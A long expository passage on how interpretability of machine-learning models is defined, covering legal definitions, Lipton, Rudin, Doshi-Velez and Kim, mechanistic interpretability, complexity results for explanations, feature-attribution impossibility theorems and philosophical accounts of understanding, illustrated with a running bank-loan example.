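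An audit lets people depend on a system that they can't follow, much as airline passengers depend on inspectors without knowing how an engine works. The EU-US list defines auditability as a system's ability to undergo assessment of its algorithms, data and design processes, and notes that the developer doesn't have to make its trade secrets public. The 2019 guidelines had already suggested measures such as traceability and auditability as substitutes when a black box can't be explained.

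Auditors have as much trouble interpreting a model's billions of weights as everyone else, so they may have to rely on tests, records and the company's procedures. Users then have to trust the auditor, whose competence and independence matter as much as the developer's.

The Illinois duty applies to developers of frontier models, so it would not normally cover a bank's small loan network. The EU Act does cover that network, but the provider of a credit-scoring system checks its own compliance, and no outsider has to assess the system before use. The Omnibus notes that, among the systems in Annex III, outside assessment currently concerns only biometric ones, such as those that identify people by their faces.

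### What an official definition settles

Official definitions establish who has which obligations. The Omnibus, for example, redefines "safety component", a term that helps determine which products contain high-risk AI. EU legislators judged the old wording too broad, and the new definition excludes components intended only for purposes such as convenience or better performance. When a system leaves the high-risk category as a result, its provider's obligations change, but its weights and the dangers it poses stay the same.

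The legislators replaced the old definition because it was a poor way of assigning duties, though it would be odd to call it false. Similarly, a law that makes people adults at 18 settles when they can sign a contract, not when they become mature. If a regulator decided that a deployer can "interpret" an output once it has received the provider's instructions, any bank that had those instructions would comply, even if its loan officers understood the network no better than before.

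## What makes a model interpretable

A legal definition sets out a bank's duties, but it doesn't determine whether anyone can follow the bank's model. Researchers have proposed several tests for that, and a model can pass one test but fail another.

### What people want from it

Lipton traces the demand for interpretability to a mismatch between what developers measure and what people care about. Developers score a model by comparing its predictions with known outcomes, which requires no interpretation. If people still want an interpretation, they must care about something the score leaves out. The aims he found in the literature were trust, clues about causes, good performance under new conditions, useful information for human decision-makers, and fairness.

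One of his examples is a model that predicted the risk of dying from pneumonia and rated patients with asthma as lower risk than others. The pattern in the data was real, because doctors had treated those patients more aggressively and fewer of them died. But a hospital that used the model to decide who needed urgent care would have withheld the treatment that was saving them, and testing its accuracy on past records would not have revealed the problem.

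Lipton is sceptical about trust as an aim of interpretability. If trust means only confidence that a model performs well, people can trust an accurate model whether or not it is interpretable. Trust might instead depend on which cases the model gets wrong. People lose little by handing control to a model that makes mistakes only where they would too, but they should supervise one that fails on cases they find easy. Test records could show which cases a model gets wrong without anyone examining how it works.

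### Three kinds of transparency

Lipton separates transparency, which concerns how a model works, from post-hoc explanation, which can be useful without showing how it works. He then distinguishes three kinds of transparency:

- A model is *simulatable* if a person can work through every step from the inputs to the prediction in a reasonable time.
- It is *decomposable* if each input, parameter and calculation makes intuitive sense.
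- It is *algorithmically transparent* if people understand the training procedure, for instance well enough to prove that it will settle on a single solution.

Later papers have changed this scheme. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, by Barredo Arrieta and colleagues, treats Lipton's three kinds of transparency as levels, so that a simulatable model is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. Under Lipton's definitions, a simulatable model can lack either of the other two properties. Anyone can work through the two-unit toy network by hand, but its training has no unique solution, because swapping the units would produce different weights and identical decisions. And if a bank renamed the inputs of its five-rule scorecard "feature 1" to "feature 5", an officer could still calculate every score but wouldn't know what the rules meant.

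*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) keeps Lipton's three terms but defines algorithmic transparency as being able to examine the mathematics from input to output. Any network with published weights would meet this definition. Modern deep networks did not meet Lipton's, because nobody could guarantee in advance that training would work on a new problem.

Decomposability can also mislead. In a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results, a weight looks like the strength of the link between that input and the outcome. Lipton points out that the weight linking vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity.

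For similar reasons, he rejects the common view that linear models are always more interpretable than deep networks. Linear models are more algorithmically transparent, but to match a network's accuracy they often need heavily processed inputs, and their weights then apply to quantities with no everyday meaning.

Post-hoc explanations include written reasons, pictures of what a network responds to, and similar past cases. Lipton notes that people are interpretable only in this sense, since they can give reasons but can't trace the workings of their brains. He also warns that a developer who designs explanations to satisfy users may produce plausible but false ones. Human decision-makers also give such explanations when they credit a student's admission to "leadership" and so disguise discrimination.

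### Presenting a model in understandable terms

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, define interpretability as the ability to explain or present a system in terms people can understand. In their view, people need it when they can't fully specify what they want from a system. A bank may want fair decisions without being able to write fairness as a formula, and engineers can't list every situation a self-driving car will meet. An explanation gives people a chance to notice what the formula or list left out.

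This incompleteness differs from ordinary uncertainty, which engineers can often measure. It also follows that some systems need no explanation, because their mistakes do little harm or because engineers have studied the problem thoroughly. Doshi-Velez and Kim's examples include sorting mail by postal code and avoiding aircraft collisions. They also say that users have confidence in collision avoidance systems, so on their account people can trust a system that nobody needs to interpret.

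They complain that researchers had relied on a notion of "you'll know it when you see it", and propose three levels of evaluation instead.

| Level | Who takes part | What researchers measure | Example for the bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application-grounded | Experts doing the real task | Whether the explanation helps them do it | Whether loan officers catch more of the model's mistakes |
| Human-grounded | Often lay people doing a simplified task | For instance, whether they can predict the model's output | Whether volunteers can predict verdicts from the rules |
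| Functionally-grounded | Nobody | A stand-in for interpretability, such as the model's size | Whether a list has 5 rules or 400 |

Functionally-grounded evaluation takes the fewest resources of the three levels, but it depends on the other two. For example, counting a model's rules is informative only if experiments have already shown that shorter rule lists help people. Doshi-Velez and Kim leave open which proxies suit which tasks.

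Doshi-Velez and Kim's definition doesn't require the presentation to be true. The bank's letters about employment records present each verdict in terms that any applicant understands. An experiment on whether officers catch mistakes might show that the letters are misleading. But the letters might still do well in a human-grounded test that Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest, in which people choose the better of two explanations.

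### Using a model to learn about something else

*Interpretable machine learning* (Murdoch, Singh and colleagues, 2019) requires two kinds of accuracy. Predictive accuracy is how well the model captures the patterns in the data. Descriptive accuracy is how well an interpretation captures what the model has learned. The paper also requires relevancy, meaning that the interpretation gives a particular audience insight into its problem. The bank's letters lack descriptive accuracy. The scorecard's rules describe it perfectly, but its predictive accuracy is so low that the rules are a poor guide to who repays.

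Murdoch and colleagues define interpretable machine learning as the use of models to extract relevant knowledge about relationships in data. The model is used to study something else, such as how brain cells respond to images. A scientist needs both predictive and descriptive accuracy, or she may learn only about the model's quirks. They say descriptive accuracy can matter more for an auditor looking for discrimination. They also warn against interpreting any part of a model that changes when someone retrains it on slightly different data.

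*Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (Sanchez and Yu, 2026) extends this framework, which Yu helped develop. It grades interpretation methods on five tiers, whose initials spell TRUST, and makes the three requirements the lowest tier. The higher tiers require a method's results to stand up to review by independent experts, to stay stable and mean the same thing to different professions, to hold across dozens of tasks, and to lead to a discovery that new experiments confirm.

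Sanchez and Yu's worked example is the iterative random forest, which combines many decision trees and keeps only the combinations of inputs that recur when researchers resample the data. In one study of an inherited heart disease, biologists reviewed the gene interactions that the method had proposed, mixed with random ones, without knowing which were which. Sanchez and Yu rate the method highly and find that several techniques for interpreting language models do poorly at particular tiers. Developing the iterative random forest inspired the framework, so its high rating is weak evidence that the tiers measure the right things. The tiers also grade trust in the method of interpretation, so a method could get a top rating for showing that a model is bad.

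### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Rudin draws a practical conclusion from the gap between a model and its explanation. Her argument has five steps:

1. An explanation of a black box is usually a separate, simpler model that imitates it.
2. No such imitation is completely faithful, so it must sometimes be wrong.
3. People can't tell when it is wrong, so they can trust neither the explanation nor the black box.
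4. For most high-stakes decisions, developers can build an interpretable model that is about as accurate.
5. They should therefore use the interpretable model.

Rudin illustrates the third step with an explanation that agrees with the black box in 90% of cases, so one explanation in ten is wrong. This is a good reason to distrust the explanations, but it doesn't show that the black box is untrustworthy. The bank's network is right for 91% of new applicants whether or not its letters are accurate.

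She has other objections that don't depend on this step. One is that an explanation can be correct and still leave out too much. Saliency maps, for example, highlight the parts of an image that influenced a network's output but don't show how the network used them. On a single photograph of a dog, the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" can look almost the same.

People are also more likely to make mistakes when they use complicated models. COMPAS, the tool that predicts rearrest, needs more than 130 inputs. If clerks mistype 1% of them, Rudin notes, more than half of the forms will contain an error (about 73% if the mistakes are independent). COMPAS also doesn't include the seriousness of the current charge, and a judge who can't see inside the model may not know to allow for that.

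Rudin suggests that the law could forbid black-box models for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker rule would require companies to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task.

She denies that *interpretable* can have one definition for all purposes. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, call a model interpretable if it obeys constraints, specific to its field, that make it easier for people to understand. A developer can build such constraints into training. In one version that Rudin describes, a computer searches for the list of rules with the lowest value of

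error rate + λ × number of rules.

If λ is 0.01, an extra rule must reduce the error rate by at least one percentage point to be worth including. Suppose a five-rule list misclassifies 15% of past borrowers and a twenty-rule list misclassifies 10%. Their totals are 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.20 and 0.10 + 0.20 = 0.30, so the computer chooses the five-rule list. The developer has to decide first that short lists are interpretable, because the formula doesn't establish that.

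Rudin and colleagues also reject the idea that an interpretable model creates trust, writing that such models "permit a decision of trust, rather than trust itself". Rudin mentions a medical network that had learned to use the word "portable" in x-ray images, which indicated the type of machine and not the patient's condition. A doctor who could see this would be right to trust the network less.

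However, people who can read a model can still misjudge how much to trust it. The loan officer can see all five rules of her scorecard, but they don't show her that 38% of its decisions are wrong.

### Whether interpretable models are less accurate

The fourth step of Rudin's argument is the most disputed. Murdoch and colleagues say simple models are sometimes less accurate on complex data, and they recommend post-hoc methods when the relationships in the data are especially intricate. Rudin says it is a myth that interpretable models must be less accurate, at least for tables of meaningful inputs such as age, income and past offences.

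Rudin's own experience began with New York's power grid, she told Scallan (2026) in an August interview, *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity*. The records were messy, and some dated back to the 1880s. A black box recommended repairs that made no sense. When Rudin switched to very simple models, the power company's engineers could see what was wrong with the models and the data, and accuracy rose well above what the black boxes had achieved. Her earlier paper adds that the algorithms had differed by at most 1% on a fixed set of data, so most of the gain seems to have come from correcting the data. That is a strong reason for developers to work with interpretable models, but it doesn't show that a black box trained on the corrected data would have done worse.

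Rudin also gave Scallan a theoretical reason. Whether someone repays a loan or commits another crime depends partly on chance, and data this noisy can't support a very complex model. Many different models then fit about equally well. Statisticians call this collection of models a Rashomon set, after the Japanese film, and if the set is large, some of the models in it are likely to be simple. Rudin and her collaborators have proved several results of this kind.

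Images, sound and text differ from tables because a single pixel or word means little by itself. Rudin and colleagues accept that neural networks do better on such data, but argue that developers can make the networks interpretable without losing accuracy. One design classifies an image by comparing parts of it with parts of training images. A person can see which parts the network matched, but not every calculation behind the match. For tables, Rudin and colleagues prefer models whose full calculations people can understand, and they acknowledge that the definition of interpretability changes for images, sound and text. They find no trade-off partly because they accept a weaker kind of interpretability where accuracy is harder to achieve.

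The evidence they give for raw data comes from computer vision. Language models are a harder case because people use them for almost any task they can put into words. Nobody has yet built a model that is interpretable by design and rivals the leading chatbots, so Rudin's proposed ban would not apply to tasks that only those chatbots do well.

### What mechanistic interpretability means by the word

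Many researchers who study language models accept that the model is a black box and try to work out what happens inside it. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, November 2026) describes interpretability as the effort to understand what models learn and why they behave as they do. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch that studies a network's internal mechanisms. Used this way, "interpretability" refers to a kind of research, and the model being studied doesn't have to be simple.

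Much of the early work was manual. Researchers inspected single units in language networks and found some that tracked quotation marks, brackets or the length of a line. In image networks, early layers responded to edges and deeper layers to more complex patterns. By mid-2024, automated methods could extract such features from networks with billions of parameters.

This research falls on both sides of Lipton's division between transparency and post-hoc explanation, which he did not regard as absolute, because it analyzes a model after training but aims to show how the model works. If an interpretable model is one that a stated audience can follow, a network could become interpretable to specialists after enough study, without any change to its weights, just as an ancient inscription becomes readable once scholars decipher the script. So far, specialists have followed particular computations,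 such as the two paths that Claude used to add 36 and 59, but not a whole large model.

Rudin wants the people who use a model to be able to check its reasoning as they use it. A loan officer can do that with a scorecard, but she could learn what specialists have found about the bank's neural network only from a report, which she would have to take on trust. If interpretability instead comes in degrees, depending on who is reading and how much work they put in, a scorecard and a well-studied network are at different points on one scale.

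Barez and colleagues are cautious about the safety benefits of mechanistic methods. They say it is unclear whether current ones can handle the critical failures that other methods miss, and that the field's scope and standards are still changing.

### Following a model and making sense of it

A person may be able to follow a model's computation without knowing what it has to do with the world. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler, 2026) uses separate terms for the two. In its usage, *interpretability* concerns a model's structure, meaning whether people can understand or approximate how it turns inputs into outputs, and *explainability* concerns its scientific content, meaning whether people can connect what they find in it to existing knowledge. Newton's law of gravity would be just as interpretable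 if the gravitational constant had another value, because the equation would have the same form.

The distinction fits the pneumonia model well. If its weights were readable, a person could see that asthma lowered the predicted risk. To explain why, she would also need to know how hospitals treat asthma patients, which isn't in the weights.

A model can more easily be interpretable without being explainable than the reverse. Physicists can often inspect the patterns that a network responds to but fail to relate them to anything physical. Gambhir and colleagues think that a model must generally be interpretable to be explainable, since people must find some structure before they can relate it to what they know. They allow for near-exceptions, such as a network that stands in for a slow simulation. The network may be very hard to follow, yet physicists can explain it if they understand, in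 physical terms, where it copies the simulation well and where it fails.

Gambhir and colleagues say that their definitions match common usage in AI, but NIST almost reverses the terms, using *interpretability* for what an output means. Rudin reserves "explainable" for black boxes that are explained by a second model. Researchers in other fields could adopt the physicists' distinction, but they would have to define the terms again.

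### Whether anyone needs the concept

In *Against Interpretability* (2020), Krishnan argues that *interpretability* and related terms have no precise meaning when applied to algorithms. Pedeferri (2021), summarizing Krishnan's paper, lists things people might want to understand, including the prediction, how the algorithm produced it and the reasons that justify it. Explaining how an algorithm produced a prediction does not necessarily justify the prediction. Krishnan compares such an explanation to asking someone why they gave an answer and being told which of their neurons fired.

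The computer scientist Kodratoff called interpretability ill-defined in 1994, according to *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018). *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* still calls it that. Rudin and colleagues accept that there is no single definition but don't think this matters much, because researchers could choose a measure of interpretability to suit the problem, as they already do with the many measures of accuracy. This is a fair reply as long as each researcher says which measure they used.

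*What is Interpretability?* (Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher, 2020) defines interpretation more precisely, as the process of turning one explanation into another that is easier to understand. The paper argues that a neural network is already explainable, because a long and complicated explanation is still an explanation, but that complexity makes it harder for people to understand. A bank would have interpreted its network if it condensed a million multiplications into "three missed payments outweighed your income". This definition makes clear what interpretation does, but it relies on the idea of understanding, which needs a theory of its own.

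Krishnan also objects that people usually want interpretability for the sake of something else, such as avoiding discrimination. A bank can check for discrimination directly by comparing its network's errors across groups of applicants. Krishnan says the focus on interpretability "artificially constrains the solution space" by treating one possible solution as if it were the problem.

Scientific practice gives her some support. AlphaFold 2 has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins. Beisbart (2026), in *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence*, thinks its record is good enough to justify believing its next prediction, or at least that the prediction is close to the truth. Mittelstadt, in *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, agrees that people may not need to know how a model works when errors have little effect or when only predictive performance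 matters. Grote, in *The Allure of Simplicity*, holds that opacity in medical AI is a problem to the extent that it makes it harder to ensure that a model works beyond the data it came from, or to help clinicians and machines decide well together.

Krishnan does not claim to have a decisive case for abandoning the concept of interpretability, and Erasmus and colleagues reply that having other solutions is no reason to stop defining it. Doshi-Velez and Kim's point about incompleteness is a better answer, because direct tests work only for harms that someone has thought of. A hospital could test the pneumonia model for accuracy and for bias by race and sex, then approve it without checking how it treats asthma, because nobody had thought to. A doctor who could read the model might notice the problem.

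## What formal definitions can prove

Krishnan complains that *interpretability* has no precise meaning. An obvious response is to define it mathematically, which lets researchers prove things about whole classes of models. But a proof covers only what its definitions and assumptions describe, and these may leave out the person who has to read the model.

### Reasons and changes for one applicant

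Suppose a bank approves a loan when at least two of three conditions hold: the applicant has a steady job, has missed no payments in the past year, and has a savings account. One applicant has a steady job, but he missed a payment in the past year and has no savings account. He meets only one condition, so the bank refuses him.

A *sufficient reason* is a set of facts about a case that fixes the outcome, whatever the other facts are. The missed payment and the lack of savings form a sufficient reason for this refusal, because with or without a job he would meet at most one condition. This is the smallest sufficient reason, because no single fact is enough. If the bank knew only about the missed payment, for example, he might still qualify through a job and savings. Pairing either fact with his steady job isn't enough either, because the outcome would then depend on the remaining fact.

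Changing one fact is enough to reverse the decision. He would get the loan if he had savings, or if he had not missed the payment. The two changes are equally small, but he can now make only the first.

An applicant who failed all three conditions would have three smallest sufficient reasons, one for each pair of failures. The bank could truthfully give her any of them.

Reasons of this kind are always faithful to the model. If a model doesn't use a fact, that fact can't appear in a smallest sufficient reason, because removing it would give a smaller reason that was still sufficient. The bank's letters about employment records would fail this test.

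Strict sufficiency can require very long reasons, so some researchers accept a set of facts that fixes the outcome with high probability. Suppose each unknown condition is as likely to hold as not. Given only the missed payment, the probability of refusal is 3/4, since three of the four combinations of job and savings lead to refusal. Adding the true fact that he has a steady job weakens the reason, because the probability of refusal falls to 1/2.

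### Ranking models by how hard they are to explain

Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, compare classes of models by how hard it is for a computer to answer such questions. For a given question, one class is more interpretable than another if the question belongs to an easier category of computing problem. They examine three classes, all with yes-or-no inputs:

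- A decision diagram is a flowchart that never asks the same question twice on one path. Decision trees are a special case.
- A linear model adds up weighted inputs and compares the total with a threshold. The bank's rule fits this form, with three weights of 1 and a threshold of 2.
- A neural network here is a layered one, like the toy loan network.

| Question | Decision diagrams | Linear models | Neural networks |
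|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest change that reverses the decision? | Fast | Fast | NP-complete |
| What is the smallest sufficient reason? | NP-complete | Fast | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Is this set of facts a sufficient reason? | Fast | Fast | coNP-complete |
| If some facts are fixed, how many of the possible cases does the model approve? | Fast | #P-complete | #P-complete |

A method is "fast" if its computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. Computer scientists believe that no fast method exists for the other categories. They also believe that Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are harder than NP-complete ones, and that #P-complete problems are harder still.

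The results broadly support the common view that networks are harder to interpret than simpler models, although networks and linear models tie on the last question. Whether decision diagrams or linear models are easier to interpret depends on the question. To find the smallest reason in a linear model, a computer can take the facts in order of how strongly each pushes toward the verdict, and stop when the remaining facts could no longer reverse it. No such shortcut is known for decision diagrams, and the problem is NP-complete even for ordinary decision trees. Counting approvals is easier with a decision diagram than with a linear model, because a computer can add them up from the bottom of the diagram to the top.

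Barceló and colleagues also show that finding the smallest change is harder for networks with 36 layers than for those with 6, provided that a further unproved assumption holds and the precision of the weights is limited.

A small change in how a reason is defined can change the answer considerably. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, distinguish the smallest reason from one that only has to contain nothing superfluous. Suppose another bank approves anyone who has a guarantor, or who has both a steady job and a clean record. For an applicant with all three, the guarantor alone is the smallest reason. The job and the clean record together are a larger reason, but neither is superfluous. In a decision tree, a computer can quickly find a reason that contains nothing superfluous.

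That is not true of reasons that only make an outcome probable, because an extra fact can weaken them. Bassan and colleagues prove that the difficulty disappears for global reasons, which describe a model's decisions on average over a fixed dataset. A computer can quickly find a global reason with nothing superfluous, even for a neural network. But the refused applicant needs a local reason. *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (2026) reports that the difficulty is still unknown for many other combinations of model and explanation.

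All these results concern the worst case as models grow, so a particular network may still be easy to explain. For example, anyone can check all eight possible applicants under the two-of-three rule. A model can also be unreadable even if a computer can answer questions about it quickly. In a decision tree with 10,000 branches, a computer can quickly find the smallest change to an application that would alter the decision, but no loan officer could follow the tree. The questions also concern explanations of single decisions, which Lipton separates from transparency. Barceló and colleagues don't claim their definition of interpretability is definitive, and they note that most definitions refer to people.

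### When importance scores are no better than guessing

Since exact reasons are hard to compute for networks, many developers use feature attribution, which gives each input a score for its influence on the output. Two popular methods, SHAP and Integrated Gradients, are both *complete* and *linear*. Complete means that the scores add up to the difference between this output and the average output for a reference group. Linear means that if a model adds up separate functions of its inputs, each input gets the score it would get from its own function alone.

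Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that users of any method with both properties can't be sure of doing better than random guessing when they infer how a model behaves near a given case. An invented example shows why. Two models score applicants on one input, monthly income, and the reference group has four people.

| Income (thousands) | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | Average score |
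|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Model B | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

An applicant with an income of 4 scores 0.5 under both models. Income is the only input, so by completeness its attribution is 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1 in both. If his income rose to 6, his score would rise to 0.7 under model A but fall to 0.3 under model B, so he can't tell from the attribution whether a higher income would raise or lower his score.

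He could work it out if he knew the model was a straight line. His income is 1 below the group's average of 5, so a line that gives him an attribution of 0.1 must fall by 0.1 for each extra thousand, as model B does. The theorem excludes this case by assuming the model could be any of a rich class, including bent ones like model A. It also assumes that inputs vary continuously and that the reference group includes cases some distance from the applicant's. Ordinary neural networks usually satisfy these assumptions.

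The theorem limits what a method can guarantee. A method has some chance of correctly recognising a model in which more income helps, and some chance of correctly recognising one in which it hurts. In the worst case, these two chances add up to at most 1, which a coin flip also achieves. The method could still do well on the models that people actually train.

Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on eight datasets, training ten networks on each. They used attributions to judge whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that input at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every test. Simpler methods, such as taking the slope of the output at the case being explained, sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images every method was close to chance.

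For a question this specific, the bank can change the income and run the network again. Testing this way may take many runs when several inputs matter. In an example with ten pixels, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect more than 90% of the models that depend on those pixels, provided the output can't change too steeply.

*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) extends the negative results to other methods. In the paper, an explanation is informative if it narrows down how the model could classify other cases more than the prediction alone does. SHAP is uninformative if the model may be any decision tree, but informative if the recipient knows that the tree is shallow. Counterfactuals are uninformative if the model may be any smooth function, but informative if the recipient knows that its output changes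 only gradually. An uninformative counterfactual can still correctly show an applicant that savings would have got him the loan, but it reveals nothing about how the model would classify other applicants.

This gives Rudin some support, since explanations of a black box seem to work best when the model is simple. But *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that attributions can fail even on extremely simple functions when a group of inputs is correlated.

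### Several explanations for one network

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability often look for a *circuit*, a part of a network that reproduces some behaviour by itself. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues asked whether the field's usual criteria identify a single explanation. They trained a network to compute XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to list every possible circuit.

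The researchers found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. On average, each circuit had about 536 valid interpretations as a series of logical steps. The researchers also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network that behaved like the algorithms' steps. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, in 159 ways altogether.

XOR shows how such explanations can describe different steps that produce identical outputs. A network might check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. It could also check for "first but not second" and "second but not first", and output 1 if either is true.

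Méloux and colleagues call two explanations incompatible if they address the same behaviour and simplify the network in the same way, but name different algorithms or put the same algorithm in different places. The condition about location seems too strict. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a miniature network that copies its input to two nodes and outputs 1 if either node is 1. Either node alone is a circuit that reproduces the output perfectly, and the two circuits are the same size, so looking for the smallest doesn't decide between them. But both pathways exist, so each explanation is incomplete and the two don't really conflict.

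In that example, only the circuit with both nodes always matches the full network under a stricter test, in which a researcher sets the nodes' values directly. If the researcher sets the first node to 1 while the input is 0, the full network outputs 1, but a circuit containing only the second node outputs 0. The number of valid explanations therefore depends partly on how strict the criteria are, though Méloux and colleagues found many even with the strict tests they used.

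Widening the hidden layers from two units to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number. These were toy networks, and listing every circuit in a large language model is impossible.

More recent work suggests that the problem persists in larger models. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that several circuits with little overlap can be faithful to the same behaviour, and *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports interchangeable circuits in language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters.

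In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) studied groups of 12 neurons in three small language models. The models answered two-step questions, such as the capital of the country that has the Eiffel Tower. Replacing the neurons' values with those from the first step alone could change the answer from "Paris" to "France". Yavuz tried all 4,096 subsets of each group. In 17 of the 28 cases where the full group changed the answer, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it. This was more common when the model was less confident, but Yavuz chose the cut-off for confidence after seeing some of the results.

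A researcher who wants to predict or steer a model may not need a unique explanation, only one that works. An investigator who wants to know why a network refused a particular applicant has more reason to worry if two different algorithms fit the network equally well.

### A reader with a fixed vocabulary

None of these results includes a reader. Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026), in *The Standard Interpretable Model*, add one by defining interpretability relative to a "bounded formal user". This user has a fixed vocabulary, a way of judging how far each word applies to a case, and limited capacity to work things out. A model is interpretable to the user if it meets three premises:

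- The model and the user agree on what the words mean. If a change makes an applicant's job steadier in the officer's judgment, the model's score for "steady job" must rise too.
- The output depends only on those words. Changing anything else about the application can't change the verdict.
- The model combines the words in a way that the user can work through. A rule with a thousand conditions fails, even if each condition is clear.

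The two-of-three rule meets the definition for any officer who agrees on the three terms. The bank's 400-rule list fails the third premise for an officer but might satisfy it for an auditor, so the definition allows for different audiences. The scorecard fails the first premise when its inputs are renamed "feature 1" to "feature 5".

Barbiero and colleagues turn each premise into a mathematical condition that developers can measure or build into a model. They conclude that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is "an artefact of model design". Their experiments only partly support this conclusion. A small language model that used only 623 named concepts predicted text far worse than an ordinary one. Adding a component that could use other information closed most of the gap, but the predictions then depended partly on information outside the user's vocabulary.

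They also measured Steerling-8B, a larger language model built around named concepts. Its predictions depended almost entirely on about 500 of its roughly 33,000 human-labelled concepts, which they acknowledge is still too many for a person to inspect easily. Restricting it to 16 concepts made its predictions worse.

Barbiero and colleagues argue that once the premises are fixed, whether a model meets them is a formal question that needs no user study. They are right, since we can prove that the two-of-three rule depends on three facts without testing it on users. They leave the choice of premises to user studies, and say it is unclear whether their three premises are exhaustive.

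Real readers can differ from the formal user. An officer's idea of a steady job may shift between applicants, and her capacity may depend on how tired she is. People may also fail to figure out a model that meets all three premises. The pronoun-counting ranking in Popowski and colleagues' experiment meets the premises for anyone who can count pronouns, but volunteers who didn't know the rule could hardly predict the ranking.

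The capacity limit also needs a source, such as tests of how well people can predict a model's output. A bank could prove that a list of twenty rules is interpretable to a user who can handle twenty, then find that its officers stop reading at the tenth.

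## What it is to understand a system

Philosophers treat understanding as something a person achieves, so one person can fail to understand a model that is clear to another. For example, whether a loan officer can work with a list of twenty rules depends on her as well as on the list. In *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, Fleisher (2022) holds that a person understands why something happened if she accepts an explanation of it and can use the causal information it contains; merely feeling that she understands is not enough.

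A person can know the reason for something without being able to use that information. *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Páez, 2020) describes a man who has often heard that greenhouse gases are warming the earth but has never thought about how. He knows why the earth is warming, but he doesn't understand why, because he couldn't say what a huge volcanic eruption would do to temperatures. Similarly, the man whom the toy network refused knows a reason once the bank tells him that his three missed payments were to blame. He understands the refusal better if he can also work out that raising his income from 4 to 6 would have outweighed the missed payments.

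Understanding comes in degrees. A climate scientist understands wildfires better than a neighbour who has only heard her explain the effect of drought, but the neighbour has still learned something. How much understanding a person needs depends on her purpose. Fleisher likewise defines a model as interpretable and transparent to a person if she can understand it to a sufficient degree.

*Understandable* and *interpretable* are not synonyms, because a person can understand a system for some purposes without following how it works. Psychologists distinguish mechanistic understanding, which concerns a thing's parts and processes, from functional understanding, which concerns its purpose. An alarm clock beeps because a circuit has closed, and also because its owner wanted to wake up then. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (Sokol and Flach, 2021) describes a similar difference between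 mental models. Someone with a functional model of a lamp knows that the switch turns it on, while someone with a structural model knows about the circuit and can apply that knowledge to other devices. A loan officer who has learned to predict the decisions of a network that gives no explanations has only a functional model of it.

Páez thinks explainable AI should aim for more than functional understanding. A person who knows only which inputs go with which outputs can't tell whether the pattern will hold for new kinds of cases, or who is responsible when it fails. A developer or a court therefore has good reason to want more. These reasons matter less for film recommendations, where Páez accepts that users don't need to know the mechanism.

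### Whether an explanation has to be true

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0* (2023), a manifesto on open problems in the field, describes three positions on whether understanding requires true explanations. The traditional view is that it does. Some philosophers hold that even a distorted or false explanation can provide understanding, and others hold that some parts of an explanation can be false, but not all. The manifesto finds no consensus on which view suits AI.

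The traditional view is persuasive in simple cases. The philosopher Pritchard imagines believing that vandals burned down his house when the real cause was faulty wiring. He clearly wouldn't understand why it burned down. Páez replies with the example of an engineer who uses Newton's physics to investigate the collapse of a bridge. Newton's theory is strictly false, but it would be odd to say that the engineer can't understand the collapse.

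Páez also gives the example of a subway map, which changes the distances between stations and the positions of the tunnels to make the network easier to understand, but must show the right lines, stations and intersections. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, uses London's Tube map to illustrate idealization, the deliberate distortion of reality in a model or theory. How much distortion is acceptable depends on what the traveller is doing. The map works well for planning a change of trains, but someone who uses it to decide whether to walk to the next station may have a much longer walk than they expected.

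Some philosophers object that the false parts of such a map are merely convenient. The straight lines make it easy to read, but passengers reach their destination because of what it gets right. This disagreement makes little difference to choosing an explanation, since on both views the explanation must be right about whatever its reader will rely on. The bank's letters about employment records fail this test because their readers would rely on the part that is false.

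Fleisher uses the idea of idealization to defend post-hoc explanations, with the popular method LIME as his main example. To explain one refusal, LIME makes many altered copies of the application, say with a different salary or debt, and records the network's decision on each. It then fits a simple weighted sum to those decisions, giving most importance to the copies closest to the original. The largest weights indicate which facts mattered most for this applicant.

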